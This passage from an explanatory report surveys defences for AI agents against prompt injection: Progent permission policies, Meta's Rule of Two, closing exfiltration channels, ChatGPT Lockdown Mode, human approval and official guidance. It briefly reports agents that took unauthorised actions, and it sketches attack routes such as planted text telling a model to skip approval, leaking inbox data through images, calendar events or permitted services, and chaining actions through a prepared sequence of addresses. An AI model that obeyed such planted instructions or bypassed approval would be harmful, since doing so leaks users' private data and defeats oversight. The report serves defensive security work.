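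Most of the improvement comes from the first policy, which the model writes before it has seen any text from a stranger. The 1.0% figure also provides little evidence about the mathematical guarantee. Every expansion was approved, so nothing prevented the permissions from growing, and the result mainly shows that the model usually wrote sensible rules. The researchers then tried three kinds of attack on the policy updates, such as text telling the model to allow the attacker's tool, and these raised the success rate only slightly. That is encouraging, but Nasr and colleagues' attacks on twelve other defences show that a persistent attacker can sometimes achieve much more.

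The tests also left out two AgentDojo goals in which the attacker promotes a hotel. Shi and colleagues consider such attacks outside Progent's scope because recommending or booking a hotel is within the permissions the task needs. Attacks that only change the text of an answer are also outside its scope. Progent also cannot yet govern agents that work by clicking on a screen, whose calls contain a screen position rather than a recipient.

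Progent's main attraction for a company with an existing agent is that it can run as a proxy between the agent and its tools, with no change to the agent's code. The proxy can't check built-in tools that bypass it, but developers who can edit the agent's code can cover those as well.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people often fail to write by hand, and that a planted instruction may cause an update to relax the rules. How well requiring approval for expanded permissions addresses the second objection depends on how well the approver reviews them.

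### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta proposed a rule that a team can apply without writing detailed policies. According to Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not work unattended. Its actions need a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers find a way to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

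The rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta", and for data theft it amounts to setting U, P or E to zero for the session. But its third property includes any change the agent can make, not just an exit, so the rule also covers attacks that delete a folder rather than steal it.

Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the user's old mail and sends replies. It has all three properties, so a spam message could make it forward her inbox to an attacker. The team can remove any one of them:

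| Property removed | How the assistant then works | What the user loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | Help with mail from anyone new | A friend forwards a stranger's text, or an attacker takes over the friend's account |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment without her real mailbox | Nearly everything she wanted it for | Little, as long as the environment contains nothing of value |
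| Unsupervised sending | It sends new mail only to trusted recipients, or after she has checked the draft | Speed, and replies while she is away | It misleads her in a summary, sends a friend a phishing link, or gets her careless approval |

The third arrangement suits most people best, because they want such an assistant to read mail from strangers and search old mail. Many people already use one in a similar way, letting it write drafts and pressing "send" themselves.

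Meta proposes similar limits for other agents. A travel assistant can search the web and use private details if a person confirms each booking and the assistant opens only web addresses returned by trusted sources. A research agent can visit any website if its browser is not logged in to any accounts. A programming agent can change a company's systems without supervision if software filters everything the agent reads by author.

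An agent can change its permissions during a session if the change prevents a stranger's text from causing it to leak private data. For example, it could browse the web, permanently switch off outside communication, and then open internal files. If it read the files first and kept its web access, instructions on a page it opened later could still cause it to send their contents to an attacker.

Starting a new session to get rid of untrusted text helps only if nothing harmful carries over from the old one. CoSnitch's instructions carried over through Copilot's memory, so a team using this defense also has to clear the memory or treat it as untrusted.

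*Agents Rule of Two* (2025), on the security weblog mbgsec, welcomed the rule as a hard boundary, along with Meta's open statement that prompt injection is unsolved. The company Evoke Security (2025) considered the rule a good starting point but not enough. It argued that restricting senders makes an agent less useful and that asking for human approval "shifts the burden to the user, which we know fails". It advises companies to map each workflow and look for the threats specific to it.

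According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), Meta's diagram of the rule labels the overlap of any two properties "Safe". But in the accompanying text, Meta claims only that the rule avoids the worst consequences of prompt injection, and says that it supplements least privilege without replacing it. An agent with two properties can still give false information. One that reads the web and fills in forms could post a stranger's advertisement under the user's name, even without access to her private data.

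The rule also requires a team to know which properties its assistant has. Copilot and Slack AI seemed only to show answers to the person who asked, but images and links in those answers served as exits for data. A team that relies on removing the third property therefore has to find and close every exit.

### Closing exits

Developers usually restrict exits by listing the addresses an assistant may contact, stopping it from displaying images, or running its code in a sandbox without a network connection. In October 2026 three US agencies recommended a stricter arrangement to companies that train and test very capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, all traffic would pass through a monitored gateway that allows only listed destinations, and each environment would be used only once. The gateway gives a company one place to record and block traffic,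 and the single-use environment prevents anything from carrying over to the next session.

The attacks of 2023 to 2026 show what such limits tend to miss:

- **Permitted services that pass data on.** Teams and Bing were on Microsoft's list and would fetch an attacker's address for anyone who asked.
- **Choices among fixed addresses.** ZombieAgent spelled out data by opening prepared addresses in order, so a rule against altering an address did not stop it.
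- **Work in the background.** In one ReLeak attack, Microsoft's servers leaked the data while processing a new file, with no browser involved.
- **Shared internal services.** Two isolated ChatGPT containers exchanged messages through the service that supplied their software packages.
- **Ordinary functions.** A calendar event or a public reply on Reddit can carry data to anyone who can see it.

OpenAI went further than most companies with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that removes whole features from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for organisations such as companies, schools and health services. In June OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts. The company aims it at a small number of people with unusual security needs, such as executives of prominent organisations, and says most users don't need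 it. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help article, gives the details:

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Only stored copies of pages |
| Images in answers | ChatGPT may not display them, and cannot fetch them from the web |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing window | No network access |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off, though users can still upload files |
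| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections |
| Connected apps in managed workspaces | The administrator decides |
| Memory and sharing of conversations | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent | Unchanged |

These restrictions would have blocked the routes that data took out in several earlier attacks. ShadowLeak needed Deep Research, ZombieAgent needed live web requests, and Zenity's theft from Google Drive needed an image. Ordinary software switches these features off, so an instruction can't make the model use them. But limiting outside requests would not by itself have closed the channel that Check Point found, because that data moved between ChatGPT accounts inside OpenAI's own systems.

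Lockdown Mode doesn't remove instructions planted in stored web pages or uploaded files, and these can still make an answer wrong. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the mode will stop all data from leaving, and lists connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks. Neither its announcement nor its help article includes test results, so they don't show how much the mode reduces the risk.

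Apps are the largest gap in managed workspaces, where Lockdown Mode does not switch them all off. OpenAI's advice to administrators treats an app's changes as possible exits:

- Apps that the company does not trust are high-risk, even if they only read.
- Changes made through a trusted app are also high-risk if an attacker might be able to see the result.
- Changes that only trusted people can see carry medium risk.
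- Reading through a trusted app is safer still, but it can supply the data that an attacker wants to steal.

A useful test for any assistant is to ask who can see the results of its actions. In the attack on Gemini, creating a calendar event would have looked harmless to an administrator who asked only whether the company trusted Google Calendar. Asking who could see the new event would have shown that data could leave through it.

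OpenAI also puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some features, such as network access for Codex, and explains the risk beside the switch. Users still decide whether to turn these features on, and those with personal accounts can also turn off Lockdown Mode for a single chat with one menu choice.

### Human approval

Nearly all these schemes rely on a person to decide the cases that software cannot. FIDES prompts the user about a recipient's address, Progent prompts the user about new permissions, and the Rule of Two requires human supervision when an agent has all three properties. The added safety depends on whether people read what they approve.

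Evoke Security treats it as known that users don't review approval requests carefully, and Meta says its rule can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning. Neither Meta nor Shi and colleagues measured how often real people approve an agent's requests or how their attention changes over many requests. Shi and colleagues assumed that Progent's "careful person" never allows unrestricted payments and always rejects a malicious address, so their 0% figure shows what an ideal reviewer could achieve. They also simulated a careless user by approving every request.

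The gap between those two users was only one percentage point on AgentDojo, because the rules had already blocked almost every attack. With no other protection, attacks on the same careless user would have succeeded 39.9% of the time. This is a good reason to put approval behind other limits instead of relying on it alone.

Even an attentive user makes mistakes over many requests. If she has a 95% chance of rejecting each malicious request, independent of the others, the chance that she approves at least one of 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

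Users should pay more attention to approval requests if they see fewer of them. In Progent's tests, only 6% of policy updates expanded the agent's permissions and needed approval. At that rate, a user whose agent made 50 updates a day would see about three requests instead of 50, including any attempt to add a stranger's address. Progent can also approve certain tools automatically, such as those that only read trusted local files. Shi and colleagues measured the number of requests but didn't test whether people judge them better when there are fewer.

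ROPE avoids some requests by accepting an address from an authenticated sender whom the user has named. Chrome's separate checking model does part of the reviewer's job. Meta is also researching agents that supervise other agents, for background work where human checks would be disruptive or ineffective. These supervisors aren't subject to fatigue, but they can make errors, and an attacker may be able to manipulate them if their input includes the attacker's text.

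The six agencies' advice is mostly about which actions should still trigger an approval request. They say the designer or operator should make that decision, not the agent. ChatGPT's plugins showed why in 2023, when text on a web page instructed the model not to ask for approval. The agencies recommend sorting actions by likely harm and by how easily they can be reversed. They want people to approve system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. For moderate risks they would accept approval by several agents, and for high risks they also want a person's approval.

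An email assistant could sort and summarise messages without asking for approval, but ask before sending each message to a new recipient. The request should show the full address and text. "Allow the assistant to send an email?" gives the user almost no information to judge by, but with those details she can see if the contents of her inbox are about to go to an unfamiliar address.

Approval doesn't help when the attack has already persuaded the user, as the hidden sales directions did in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

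Some failures also happen too fast for a person to intervene. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop worried that automated attacks and agent failures might outpace human responders. Automatic limits, such as an hourly cap on the messages an agent may send, are more useful in such cases.

### Official advice and binding rules

Most of what governments have published about securing agents is advice. The six agencies' guidance of May 2026 is the most detailed, and it recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access. Taken literally, this would rule out many of the agents that companies now connect to mailboxes, because nearly all mailboxes contain something sensitive.

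The agencies refer readers to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and to OWASP's generative AI project for a list of threats to check a design against. OWASP is an industry group that publishes widely used rankings of software risks. Using either resource is voluntary.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the advice recommends sandboxes, human oversight and tightly controlled access, and the centre plans to replace it with formal guidance. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the centre also wants companies to log and monitor their agents and to have an emergency shutdown.

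NIST is still working out how agents should identify themselves, and it plans a project to demonstrate how they could prove who they are and what they may do. In a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), NIST asks how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme note for a conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still open for comments in November. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US administration's term for AI.) For now, companies that want separate identities for their agents have to adapt standards written for people and ordinary programs.

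On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to reduce the damage, with comments open until 18 December. The draft is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary and sets no requirements.

The October advice on network gateways comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Its ten voluntary practices cover agents that take "uninstructed" actions. The agencies exclude actions an attacker directed, so a theft like EchoLeak would not count. A company with separate plans for misbehaving agents and outside attacks could be slow to respond when it doesn't yet know which it faces. Tight permissions and a monitored gateway would help with both.

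The European Commission's decision on Android, by contrast, is legally binding, but only on Google, and it does not tell companies how to limit an assistant they already use.
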